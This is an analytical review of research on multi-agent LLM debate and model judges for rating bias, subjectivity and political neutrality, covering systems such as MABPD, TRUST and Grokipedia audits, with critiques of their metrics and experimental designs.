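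The comparison also removes the whole debate module, leaving only the rules for clear cases. Those rules are deliberately conservative, so the system misses many subtler cases. A fair test would replace only the formula with another way of deciding the same cases, such as a majority vote on the same three claims. Such a vote might have recovered most of the 451 sentences. It would have reached the same verdict as the system in the worked calculation above and in all three example sentences in the paper.

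Joshi and colleagues say the most informative next step would be to compare decision rules on fixed agent outputs. However, they saved only the final verdicts and confidences, and the service that ran the model no longer offers it.

Another result makes it harder to credit the debate. When the researchers replaced the models behind the evidence and framing agents with weaker ones, F1 fell by only 0.1. They take this as a sign that the design works with any model. It could equally mean that those two agents' judgements matter little, since the bias agent has half of the role weight. They did not test the system with each of the two agents removed in turn.

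In the other result, a single judge on a larger model, Qwen-3.5 with 122 billion parameters, was 80.5% accurate on the test sentences, compared with 69.7% for the Llama bias agent and 83.5% for the full system. Switching models thus closed most of the gap without a second agent. The full system also used about 6.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, enough for a panel of six independent answers.

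### Quotations as a safeguard

Requiring agents to quote the text as evidence is still attractive for any rating debate, because it stops them from swaying the result with vague impressions or invented passages and lets a person check the quotations afterwards. Joshi and colleagues' program searches the text for each quotation before counting it, but it accepts matches with as little as 30% overlap, so an altered quotation could still be counted.

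No version of MABPD ran without the evidence factor, so it is unknown whether the requirement improved the system's verdicts. There is reason to doubt that it was the important part, because it guards against false accusations of bias, which were rare, and the more common error was missing bias. The bias agent alone had a precision of 90.1%, and the full system's precision was lower.

A text can also be wrongly rated as biased on the basis of a genuine quotation. The false alarms were mostly factual reports about partisan events, along with stories about disasters and crimes, where strong words are hard to avoid. The texts did contain loaded words, but those words didn't come from any slant by the reporter.

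The rule has a worse problem with omission. If an article leaves out the other side's case, there is no phrase to quote, and a claim of bias without a quotation has a weight of zero. Joshi and colleagues sorted 100 of the biased sentences that the system had missed and put 46% down to omission, 32% to one-sided choice of sources and 22% to subtle framing. They blame the omissions on the model's lack of outside knowledge and suggest letting it look things up. That would only help if the rule changed too, so that an agent could cite a missing fact from another source as evidence. (The categories are also a little surprising for a dataset about word choice, so the exact percentages may not mean much.)

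The system did worse on whole articles. On 644 articles from a 2019 contest on detecting hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news, it was right 75.0% of the time, while the best trained system had reached 82.2%. It caught 88.8% of the hyperpartisan articles (recall), but only 61.4% of the articles it flagged were hyperpartisan (precision). By these figures, about 37% of the articles were hyperpartisan, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 63% of the time.

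Joshi and colleagues suspect that the opinionated style of these articles led the system to rate them as biased. The evidence factor may also have contributed, because it reaches full weight at three quotations whether the text is a 30-word sentence or a 600-word article, and three loaded phrases are much easier to find in the article. But length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was 80.6% on the 206 longest articles, which the researchers had cut to 600 words, and 72.4% on the shorter ones.

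The one-way verifier, another safeguard against false alarms, did not always work. Joshi and colleagues found that in 11 of the 100 debate logs they reviewed, the verifier accepted a bias agent's confident but wrong argument. They recommend sending a text to a human if the agents disagreed strongly but the verifier was very sure, and requiring the verifier to write out the best case for "neutral" before deciding.

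### Debate against a vote on subjective sentences

*CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues, 2025) did compare debate with a vote, on a closely related task. CheckThat! is an annual competition in which teams label the same texts, in this case deciding whether sentences from news articles were objective or subjective, meaning that they expressed their author's opinion. The team tried several methods on English sentences before choosing one to enter. In the debate, one agent explained why the sentence was subjective, another explained why it was objective, and a third gave the verdict. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

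| Method | Macro F1 | Precision, subjective | Recall, subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge with guidelines | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| One judge with guidelines and six examples | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Debate | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Vote among five models | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Including six labelled examples in the prompt helped almost as much as a debate and needed one answer instead of three. The advocates' prompts contained the guidelines but no examples, so the 0.66 in the first row may be the fairer baseline, and the debate improved on it considerably. Without results from a vote among three plain GPT-4o-mini judges, we can't tell how much of that gain comes from the arguments.

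The vote scored highest overall, though it had the advantage of five different models, including some much larger ones and one trained on the task. The debate found more of the subjective sentences but also raised more false alarms, much as MABPD's debate module did with biased sentences. Someone who wants to catch as many subjective sentences as possible might prefer the debate. Elbouanani and colleagues entered a panel of models that did not debate and came third in English, with a score of 0.774.

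In another CheckThat! task, on tweets about science, a debate looked much better in development than in the contest. Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu (2025), in *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025*, had five small models discuss each tweet under a chairperson until 80% of them agreed or five rounds had passed. On the 137 development tweets, this "council" had an average F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the best single model. On the test tweets, it ranked eighth of ten at spotting scientific claims, first for references to studies, and ninth for mentions of scientific entities.

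The council's F1 for scientific claims fell from 0.88 on the development set to 0.73 on the test set. The first figure was not very reliable, because the development set had only 26 tweets with such claims, and they made up 19% of that set but 50% of the test set. The council members also voted before their discussion, but Saraç and colleagues don't report a score for those first votes, which would have shown what the discussion added.

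### Four separate judges for Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had several models rate the neutrality of articles without letting them confer. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, written entirely by its model Grok and promoted as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. The study covered both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rated every article once.

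The prompt names the politician and defines a neutral text based on Wikipedia's policy. A neutral text presents all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, does not take sides, separates facts from opinions, does not exaggerate fringe views or state seriously contested claims as fact, and keeps an impartial tone without persuasive or judgemental language. The judge then writes an explanation of up to 300 characters and picks one of five labels: strongly biased against the politician, somewhat biased against, fully neutral, somewhat biased in favour, or strongly biased in favour. The researchers coded these from −2 to 2.

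Across the four judges, 39% of the ratings for Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of those for Wikipedia articles were something other than neutral. The individual judges differed enormously:

| Judge | Grokipedia rated neutral | Wikipedia rated neutral | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok-4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
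| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

All four judges rated Grokipedia worse all round than the other encyclopedia, even Grok, which had written it. But they disagreed on whether Grokipedia is mostly neutral or mostly biased. The comparison between the encyclopedias is much more reliable than the absolute figures, because a judge's strictness affects its ratings of both.

The four judges all gave the same label to only 24% of articles, but their labels were within one point of each other for 88%. Judges one point apart can still disagree about whether an article is biased, since "fully neutral" is one point from both "somewhat in favour" and "somewhat against". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.403. Pairwise weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, ranged from 0.363 for Claude and DeepSeek to 0.621 for Claude and Grok.

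A consensus rating would have hidden most of these differences between the judges. If Claude rates an article 1 and the other three rate it 0, a majority vote makes it neutral, and a debate might well do the same. Over hundreds of such articles, the results would no longer show Claude's much larger gap between the encyclopedias or Grok's unusually small one. If a debate instead settled on Claude's rating, the result would hide that three judges had seen no bias.

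The separate scores also show that Claude rated 55.1% of articles as biased in the politician's favour and 19.8% as biased against, while the other judges split their non-neutral ratings more evenly. This suggests that Claude wasn't simply stricter. It may detect mild flattery in articles that the others rate as neutral, or it may mistake an ordinary list of a politician's achievements for praise.

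The audit gives no way to decide between these, because no human rated any of the articles. Older tests can't settle it either. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), the best prompt identified edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but the models were GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Different models already had opposite tendencies, and no change of prompt removed them.

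The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia, so it could favour Wikipedia's articles. Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and had the judges rate 100 pairs of articles again. The label stayed the same in 86% of cases, so the definition probably made little difference. Some of the changes may be random, since nobody measured how often a judge changes its label when the prompt stays the same. The four models may also share a preference for Wikipedia's style if they all learned from it what an encyclopedia should sound like. Removing the definition would not reveal this preference, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges.

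### Which politicians each encyclopedia favours

An average rating can also hide opposite biases towards different people. Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician to expert scores for their party's positions and estimated how the ratings changed with ideology. On Grokipedia, ratings were 0.22 points more favourable when a politician's party was one standard deviation further to the economic right, but there was no such effect on Wikipedia. Party support for LGBT equality was associated with slightly more favourable ratings on Wikipedia (0.08) and less favourable ones on Grokipedia (−0.10).

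Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians by how conservative each biography's author seemed. The author seemed more conservative on Grokipedia for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of the Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the author's apparent conservatism rose with the politician's own, about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia pushes liberals' biographies to the left and conservatives' to the right more than it favours a party. An overall average for Grokipedia would miss this because the two shifts partly cancel out.

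### Disagreement as a result

Some systems report the disagreement between agents instead of trying to resolve it. In *NewsLens*, Bose (2026), in *NewsLens*, has a progressive agent and a conservative agent analyse the same article without seeing each other's work, since the second might otherwise anchor on the first. A further agent lists what each side's reading leaves out. The measure of disagreement is the share of words that the two analyses do not have in common:

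$$\mathrm{PDS}=1-\frac{|L\cap R|}{|L\cup R|},$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the sets of words in the two analyses.

The measure is crude because two agents can make the same point in different words. One Al Jazeera article about Kashmir scored 0.857 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.220 with Mistral 7B. Another article scored 1.0, the maximum, when the conservative agent's output was cut off. Bose tested only 15 articles, with very small models, so *NewsLens* is more useful as a design than as evidence.

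Numerical ratings from separate judges are easier to compare, and researchers have checked some of them against human ratings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the median rating of three model judges with that of three human annotators on the stance of 200 texts. The correlation was 0.85, and the two medians were on the same side of neutral 80.5% of the time. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.626, between the mean of three judges and the mean human rating of political lean, but its 100 texts were deliberately taken from the condition on which the judges agreed least.

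*Poli-Bias* (2026) shows more directly why the disagreements are worth keeping. Claude and GLM-4.7 rated pairs of responses about international conflicts, and two students rated 50 of the pairs without seeing the models' scores. On the half drawn at random, Claude's weighted kappa with the students was 0.69, and the students' with each other was 0.81. On the half where the two models had disagreed, Claude's kappa with the students fell to 0.24, while the students' with each other was 0.67.

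People could mostly agree on those pairs, so they were not hopelessly ambiguous. The models' disagreement was a sign that Claude's rating was unreliable, and a researcher could have used it to decide which pairs to send to a human. On average, the students' scores were 0.30 points above Claude's and 0.55 below GLM-4.7's, so averaging the two models' scores would have given a result only about 0.13 points too high overall. If one model had persuaded the other in a debate, their average would have moved away from the students' scores, and researchers could no longer have used disagreement to spot unreliable ratings.

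## TRUST: three advocates rating political statements

TRUST is a system for grading political statements, developed at Democracy Intelligence, a non-profit company in Berlin. Its three agents start from different attitudes and can read one another's scores, unlike the four separate judges in the Grokipedia study. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tests whether the agents revise their scores differently when they can see which models their peers are. It also compares a mixed team of models with teams made of a single model. But no human rated the statements, so the experiment can't show which team rates them best.

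### From three opinions to one grade

Before the advocates score a statement, a fact-checking model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) sends all three of them its findings. The critical advocate looks for weaknesses, the balanced advocate weighs the evidence on both sides, and the charitable advocate reads the statement in its strongest plausible form. Each gives three scores from −2 to +2:

- Logos, for the quality of the factual argument
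- Ethos, for respect toward political opponents and social groups
- Pathos, for emotional appeal and whether the statement encourages social cohesion

A fixed rule, applied without a language model, takes the median of the advocates' scores on each dimension, combines the medians using set weights, and converts the total to a grade from A to E.

The grade is the median of the three advocates' scores. If the critical advocate gives the lowest score and the charitable advocate the highest, as their roles suggest, the grade is the balanced advocate's score. The other two can then affect the grade only by getting the balanced advocate to change its score.

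If the variance of the three advocates' scores is above a threshold, a second round begins. Each advocate sees the scores, reasons and model names of the other two, and may revise its own scores while staying in its role.

The normal threshold is 0.8, but Dietrich lowered it to 0.2 to produce more second rounds. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.22, so a single one-point difference was enough to trigger one if the program checks each dimension separately. Many of the disagreements in the experiment would therefore not have led to a second round at the normal threshold.

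### A coefficient for movement toward peers

Dietrich measured the revisions with the Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC), adapted from a measure that Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had devised for questions with known answers. For one advocate and one dimension, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be its scores in the two rounds and $\bar p$ the average of its two peers' first-round scores. The signal is

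$$(s_2-s_1)\times\operatorname{sign}(\bar p-s_1),$$

where the sign is +1 if the peers' average is higher than the advocate's own score and −1 if it is lower. The IBC is the mean of these signals over all advocates, dimensions and second rounds. It leaves out cases where the advocate already matched its peers' average.

Suppose an advocate starts at −1, is shown peer scores averaging 0.5, and revises its score to 0. The change is 0 − (−1) = 1. The peer average is above the advocate's first score (0.5 − (−1) = 1.5), so the sign is +1 and the signal is 1. An unchanged score would give a signal of 0, and a revision to −2 would give −1.

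The formula uses the direction of the peers' average but not its distance. An advocate that moved from −1 to 2 would have a signal of 3, even if it passed its peers' average and ended up just as far from it as before.

Something similar happens in the paper's example, a statement that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. GPT-5.2, as the balanced advocate, gave it 0 for Logos, while Gemini gave −1 and Claude gave 0. GPT then lowered its score to −1. The signal is +1, even though GPT was 0.5 points from its peers' average both before and after the revision. If the other two kept their scores, this revision changed the median from 0 to −1.

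Dietrich calls a positive signal sycophancy, but it's hard to say whether GPT was being sycophantic here. GPT had already objected in its first explanation that the claim was "asserted too definitively". In its second, it made much the same objection but this time took off a point. Gemini's reasons may have convinced GPT that the flaw was serious. GPT may also have agreed with Gemini without good reason, or scored the same flaw differently the second time.

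That last possibility can produce a high IBC without any influence. If three advocates ignored one another and gave a statement 0 or 1 at random, with equal chances, in each round, the IBC would be 0.5. An advocate that gave 0 while its peers averaged more would rise by 0.5 on average in the next round, and one that gave 1 while its peers averaged less would fall by 0.5 on average. Both changes are toward the peers' average from the earlier round.

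This is regression to the mean. An unusually low score tends to be below the peers' scores and to rise when the advocate scores again. Real advocates are probably much less random than this, so we can't use the example to estimate how much of the measured IBC is noise. A no-peer control would have made that estimate possible, but the study did not include one.

### Three single-model teams and a mixed team

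Dietrich used 30 English statements. Ten had a clear ideological leaning, ten were about disputed evidence, and ten were about contentious US political issues, many of them involving minorities, opponents or democratic institutions. The published list doesn't seem to be the one used, since the results mention a gun control statement that isn't on it. Each team rated every statement five times in each version of the experiment.

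One team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for all three advocates, one used Gemini 2.5 Flash and one used GPT-5.2. The mixed team, which is TRUST's normal setup, had Gemini as the critical advocate, GPT as the balanced one and Claude as the charitable one.

The table shows the results from one set of runs with all model names visible. Consensus means a variance below 0.2. The last column also includes the runs in which the advocates already agreed in the first round, which Dietrich's consensus rate leaves out.

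| Team | IBC | Second rounds, of 150 runs | Consensus after a second round | Consensus in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.220 | 96 | 45% | 65% |
| Gemini | 0.407 | 135 | 30% | 37% |
| GPT | 0.644 | 58 | 45% | 79% |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 105 | 61% | 73% |

Dietrich concludes that mixed teams are more robust, partly because the mixed team had the highest consensus rate, resolving 61% of its disagreements. But each team had different disagreements to resolve, and the GPT team agreed from the start in 92 of 150 runs, so it ended in agreement more often overall.

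Dietrich also says the mixed team was less sycophantic than the single-model teams. This is true of only two of the three, because the mixed team's IBC was lower than the GPT and Gemini teams' but higher than the Claude team's.

A high IBC doesn't necessarily lead to agreement, because the advocates revise at the same time. If one advocate gives a 0 and another a −1, and each adopts the other's score, both signals can be positive while the disagreement remains. This may partly explain why the GPT team had by far the highest IBC but reached consensus in fewer than half of its second rounds.

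Consensus rates also varied with the kind of statement. The Gemini team reached consensus in 6% of its second rounds on the ideological statements and 68% of those on the statements about contentious US issues. The mixed team reached it in 56% and 78%, respectively. Dietrich suggests that advocates agree more easily when a statement shows clear respect or disrespect for a group.

Dietrich's evaluation leaves unclear whether a system that rates political statements should aim for consensus. The GPT team rarely disagreed about the ideological statements, with only 10 second rounds in 50 runs. Dietrich counts this against the team because the advocates are supposed to disagree, but credits the mixed team for ending its disagreements. Without reference ratings, we can't tell whether either team's agreement was a good sign.

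Agreement after discussion can even come with more shared mistakes. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer questions, some with known answers, and compared debate with a no-peer control. In the three small models they tested, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate.

### Hiding the model names

The advocates saw the fact-checking model's name in the fact-checker's findings and their peers' model names in the second-round messages. Dietrich hid only the peers' model names in one condition, and hid both the peers' and the fact-checker's in the other. Each condition had its own comparison runs in which all the names were visible.

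These are the IBCs. A positive difference means that the advocates moved further toward their peers when they could see the names.

| Team | All visible | Peers' names hidden | Difference | All visible, repeated | All names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.220 | 0.230 | −0.009 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| Gemini | 0.407 | 0.425 | −0.018 | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| GPT | 0.644 | 0.641 | +0.003 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
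| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.351 | +0.003 | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

Hiding only the peers' names had almost no effect. Hiding all names lowered the IBC of the three single-model teams and raised that of the mixed team. Dietrich concludes that the two kinds of names have opposite effects that cancel out, so hiding only one kind would wrongly suggest there is no identity bias.

I don't think the design supports this.

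When Dietrich hid only the peers' names, the fact-checker's name stayed visible in both sets of runs, so its effect drops out of the comparison and can't cancel another effect. The simpler explanation is that the peers' names made almost no difference.

Dietrich estimates the effect of the fact-checker's name by subtracting the first difference from the second, which gives +0.040 for Claude, +0.055 for Gemini, +0.084 for GPT and −0.034 for the mixed team. But this estimate includes the gap between the two sets of runs with all names visible, whose IBCs differed by 0.009 to 0.062 even though their instructions were identical.

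Comparing the two "hidden" columns avoids this problem, because they differ only in whether the fact-checker's name was visible. The effect is then +0.022 for Claude, −0.007 for Gemini, +0.075 for GPT and −0.071 for the mixed team. The sign for Gemini has flipped, so the pattern Dietrich reports for all single-model teams no longer holds. Dietrich says none of the differences in the table is statistically significant and calls them directional estimates.

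The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Dietrich suggests that the fact-checker's name strengthens a sense of shared identity when all the advocates are the same model. But the fact-checker was always Gemini, so the Claude and GPT teams saw the name of a different model. In the minimum-wage example, GPT also wrote in both rounds that it had received no fact-check.

Names may still affect ratings by amounts too small to detect with five runs per statement. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three newer models score the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave documents labelled as a rival model's work 0.28 points more on average than unlabelled ones, while Gemini 4 Argon gave them 0.18 points less.

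Some documents showed larger effects than the averages. With the rival label, Claude scored an article about chess 0.77 points higher and a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. Effects in TRUST could differ similarly between statements even if the average is small, although Popov's judges worked alone, without seeing anyone else's scores.

Removing the models' names may not conceal their identities either. GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" so often that the phrase almost identified it. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which of four models had written each of 900 anonymised analyses. Claude was right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and almost always right after seeing labelled examples. A small trained classifier did nearly as well on new statements, with a macro F1 of 0.978.

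Dietrich therefore recommends paraphrasing the advocates' messages, although this could change their meaning. However, a model that can identify an author when asked may not do so while rating a statement, and even if it does, the identification may not affect the score.

### Knowing which answer is one's own

Choi and colleagues found much larger effects by hiding which answer was an agent's own and which came from a peer. Their agents were copies of one model and never saw model names. The ordinary prompt labelled the two answers as the agent's own and the peer's, while the anonymised prompt listed them in random order without labels.

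Their theory extends the urn model from *Debate or Vote*, in which an agent adds one ball for every answer it sees. Now it can add more for a peer's answer than for its own, or the reverse. Let $a_{\text{peer}}$ and $a_{\text{self}}$ be the balls the agent already has for the two answers, $w_{\text{peer}}$ and $w_{\text{self}}$ the balls it adds, and $N$ the total afterwards. If the answers differ, the chance of adopting the peer's answer minus the chance of keeping its own is

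$$\Delta=\frac{(a_{\text{peer}}-a_{\text{self}})+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{self}})}{N}.$$

The first bracket is what the agent already believed, and the second is identity bias. Suppose an agent has three balls for its own answer and two for its peer's. If it gives each answer a weight of 1, it ends up with four balls for its own and three for its peer's, so $\Delta=-1/7$ and it will probably keep its answer. If it gives the peer's answer a weight of 1.5 and its own 0.5, it has 3.5 balls for each and is equally likely to choose either. The label alone has changed $\Delta$ by 1/7, or about 0.14.

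Choi and colleagues define the IBC as this change, $\Delta$ with labels minus $\Delta$ without them. Dietrich's IBC measures all movement toward peers, whatever the cause, so the values from 0.22 to 0.64 in TRUST are not estimates of identity bias. Only the difference in Dietrich's IBC between visible and hidden names serves a similar purpose to the original measure.

The original IBC was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four question sets, so labels usually made agents favour their peers' answers. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. When it disagreed with a peer with labels present, it adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

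An even split is expected when two copies of a model see two unlabelled answers, since neither copy has a reason to prefer the one it wrote. The result shows that the labels had mattered, but not that the agents now judged the arguments well. With anonymised answers, Qwen2.5-32B gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, and adopted a peer's correct answer 15% less often. But accuracy stayed about the same across the tests, as the theory predicts, because removing the labels gives the agents no new information about which answer is right.

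Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, reduced the IBC in all three models tested, from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5-32B. This only weakly supports Dietrich's view that varied teams are less prone to identity bias, because the personas in each debate still ran on the same model. All the questions also had known answers, and most of the models were small.

Other experiments confirm that attribution matters even when the text stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored items 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the items were labeled as the judges' own work, regardless of who produced them. Batra and colleagues found that a message's influence on an agent changed substantially when they attributed the message to that agent instead of a peer. A peer's stated track record also affected answers more than its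 professional status did.

Hiding the source could therefore be useful in a rating debate even if model names have little effect. It might also make criticism more direct. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), which had agents debate how to clean data, critics hedged their objections when they could see the other agent's role and rejected faulty plans outright when they couldn't. Accuracy did not change significantly across 50 tasks.

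### Do the advocates keep to their roles?

TRUST depends on its advocates taking different positions. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether they do by having Mistral Large classify 450 explanations from the mixed team by their attitude to the statement. The classification matched the intended role for 80% of the critical advocate's texts and 89% of the balanced advocate's, but only 10% of the charitable advocate's. Of the charitable advocate's 150 texts, Mistral Large classified 69 as critical and 66 as balanced.

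The 10% partly reflects a strict definition. The charitable prompt instructed Claude to interpret ambiguity positively and score borderline cases generously, but the classifier required an attempt to legitimise the statement's position, which is a stronger criterion. Claude could therefore follow its prompt on a clearly false statement and still be classified as critical. The prompt also always gave the fact-check precedence over the model's own training. No human classified the texts to check the classifier's results.

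Dietrich then wrote a new prompt that told the charitable advocate to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even in statements that the fact-check contradicted. With this prompt and no other advocates, Claude kept its role in 39% of English texts and Mistral Large in 67%. Mistral also classified the texts, including its own, which may explain part of its lead.

About 62% of Claude's lapses were classified as critical, compared with 31% of Mistral's, which were more often balanced.

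Whether Claude's texts counted as charitable depended heavily on the Logos score it gave. They always did when the score was positive, about half the time when it was 0, and never when it was −1. Gemini, the critical advocate, showed the reverse pattern in a similar test. It kept its role every time it gave −2, 78% of the time when it gave −1, and never when it gave 0 or above.

Dietrich infers that the facts override the role, and that contradictory facts set an absolute limit on how charitable an advocate can be. But the advocate produces the Logos score and the explanation together, so a low score and a critical explanation may both express the same opinion. The limit also isn't absolute for every model, since Mistral stayed charitable in 31% of the English texts it scored −1.

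The choice of fact-checker also had some effect. When Perplexity's model replaced Gemini as the fact-checker for German statements, Claude's rate fell from 48% to 33%. Perplexity's model found about twice as many contradictions per statement as Gemini. The significance test (p = 0.007) treats 150 texts as independent, but there were only 30 statements, with five texts on each, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

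It may be right for a charitable advocate to stop defending a false claim, but doing so can change the grade, which is the median of the three scores regardless of who gives them. If the critical, balanced and charitable advocates give −1, 0 and 1, the median is 0. If the charitable advocate gives −1 instead, the median becomes −1. In the strict–lenient debates of Song and colleagues, the lenient judge yielded during the discussion, whereas Claude often abandoned the charitable role with no other advocate present.

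The lapses also complicate Dietrich's explanation that the mixed team's consensus rate was high because each role contributes a distinct perspective. The 450 texts came from that team, and in nine out of ten cases its charitable advocate did not sound charitable. Some disagreements may have been easy to resolve because two of the advocates were already making similar criticisms.

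## Debating opinion questions that have no correct answer

Agents rating an essay can argue about its text, but on a survey question, such as whether the United States can trust Japan, they have only their own opinions, and no answer is correct. Such questions make it easier to distinguish an agent saying it agrees with a peer from an agent changing its own answer, although the two look alike in a transcript.

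*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tracked both on 50 questions from international surveys, each with a fixed list of answers. One team had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another had three different OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), and a mixed team had Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Debates between two members lasted four turns, and debates among three lasted five.

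Each member first chose an answer alone and explained it in a paragraph. At every later turn, it replied to a peer, labelled how far it agreed with the peer's message, and restated its own answer and position. Peers saw only the reply. Each turn was also set to a friendly, hostile or neutral tone. Under the friendly instruction, the member was to look for common ground and concede readily. Under the hostile one, it was to look for weaknesses and not agree just to be agreeable. The neutral setting added no instruction. Qian fixed the tones in advance and balanced them across the questions, so differences between them show the effect of the instructions.

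Qian took five measurements of the debates:

- **Stated agreement:** the member's own label, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
- **Agreement in the text:** the label that an outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the reply without seeing the member's label or the tone.
- **Change at a turn:** whether the member's answer or main conclusion differed from its previous one.
- **Change in probabilities:** how likely the model was to pick its earlier answer again, and how strongly it endorsed its earlier paragraph.
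- **First versus last position:** whether the member's answer at its last turn matched the one it gave before the debate.

### Agreement that depends on the prompt

The table shows the percentage of replies in which members said they strongly agreed with their peer. The last column shows how often they leaned towards disagreement under the hostile instruction.

| Team | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Leaning disagree, hostile |
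|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pairs | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| One family, pairs | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| Mixed, pairs | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 43.7 |
| One model, threes | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| One family, threes | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 | 18.1 |
| Mixed, threes | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 | 38.5 |

Strong agreement ranged from 70.7 to 96.3% in friendly replies and from 9.5 to 19.3% in hostile ones. With no tone instruction, members agreed almost as often as when the prompt told them to seek common ground, so agreement seems to be their default. Even hostile replies were almost never labeled "strongly disagree", a label that appeared on 9 of 7,797 replies in the whole study. Copies of one model mostly shifted to "leaning agree", while the mixed teams disagreed much more.

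The members' replies generally changed along with their labels. Gemini's label matched the member's own on 81.8 to 92.2% of the replies it read, depending on the team. However, it labeled 19 to 28% of the "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement, so members sometimes expressed stronger agreement than their own labels indicated.

Agreement in a transcript can therefore result from the agents' instructions. This matters for any debate that stops when the agents say they agree, as debates did under the consensus rules that Kaesberg and colleagues tested. A friendly prompt would probably shorten such a debate and a hostile one would prolong it, even if the agents gave the same answers in both. Qian used only one wording for each tone, so the size of the effect may differ with other prompts.

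### Stated agreement and changed answers

Members rarely changed their answers. Their first and last choices were the same in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the team. In the pairs, members switched options at 4.1 to 5.2% of turns.

These low rates partly reflect how rarely the members disagreed. Only 12% of the sampled turns in single-model pairs came after a reply that leaned towards disagreement, compared with 20% in same-family pairs and 26% in mixed pairs. By the paper's counts, members changed their conclusion after such a reply in 17 of 77 turns in single-model pairs (22%), 24 of 136 in same-family pairs (18%) and 19 of 176 in mixed pairs (11%). Disagreement therefore changed conclusions much more often than the overall rates suggest. Members of mixed pairs disagreed most often but were the least likely to change their conclusion in response, perhaps because two copies of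 one model that start with different answers often differ only by chance.

In the two OpenAI-only teams, members switched options every time they strongly agreed with a peer's pushback. That is close to a tautology, since they had just endorsed an argument against their own view. But in the mixed pairs, members kept their answer in 9 of the 20 cases where they said they strongly agreed.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look, because a label applies to the peer's message, not the survey question. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra rejected two of Inkling's reasons but still labelled its reply "strongly agree", because they had reached the same conclusion. Inkling accepted the corrections, rewrote its paragraph and kept its answer.

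In a published example of a real switch, Terra was asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable and first answered that it was "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that people normally take the question to be about whether same-sex relationships are legitimate, and Terra changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Terra's reading of the question changed, but its position on same-sex relationships stayed much the same. An argument about what a 3 means in a rubric could change a score in the same way.

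A model can keep the same answer while its probability of choosing that answer changes. Qian could read these probabilities only for Qwen and Inkling, whose weights are public. Once a model had stated an answer, the average probability that it would choose that option again rose between turns from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. The largest increase came when Qwen first stated an answer in the conversation. The option it chose had a probability of 45.9% before that and 93.0% afterwards. Much of the stability may therefore come from models repeating an answer that is already in the conversation.

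In the other probability test, each model rated its earlier paragraph from 1 to 7, once after reading the peer's argument and once, as a control, after reading filler text of about the same length. When both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's barely changed (6.97 and 6.84). Qwen kept its answer but rated its own reasoning lower, which a count of switched options would not show. Qian turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these measurements, so they may not match how the models would have answered in the debate.

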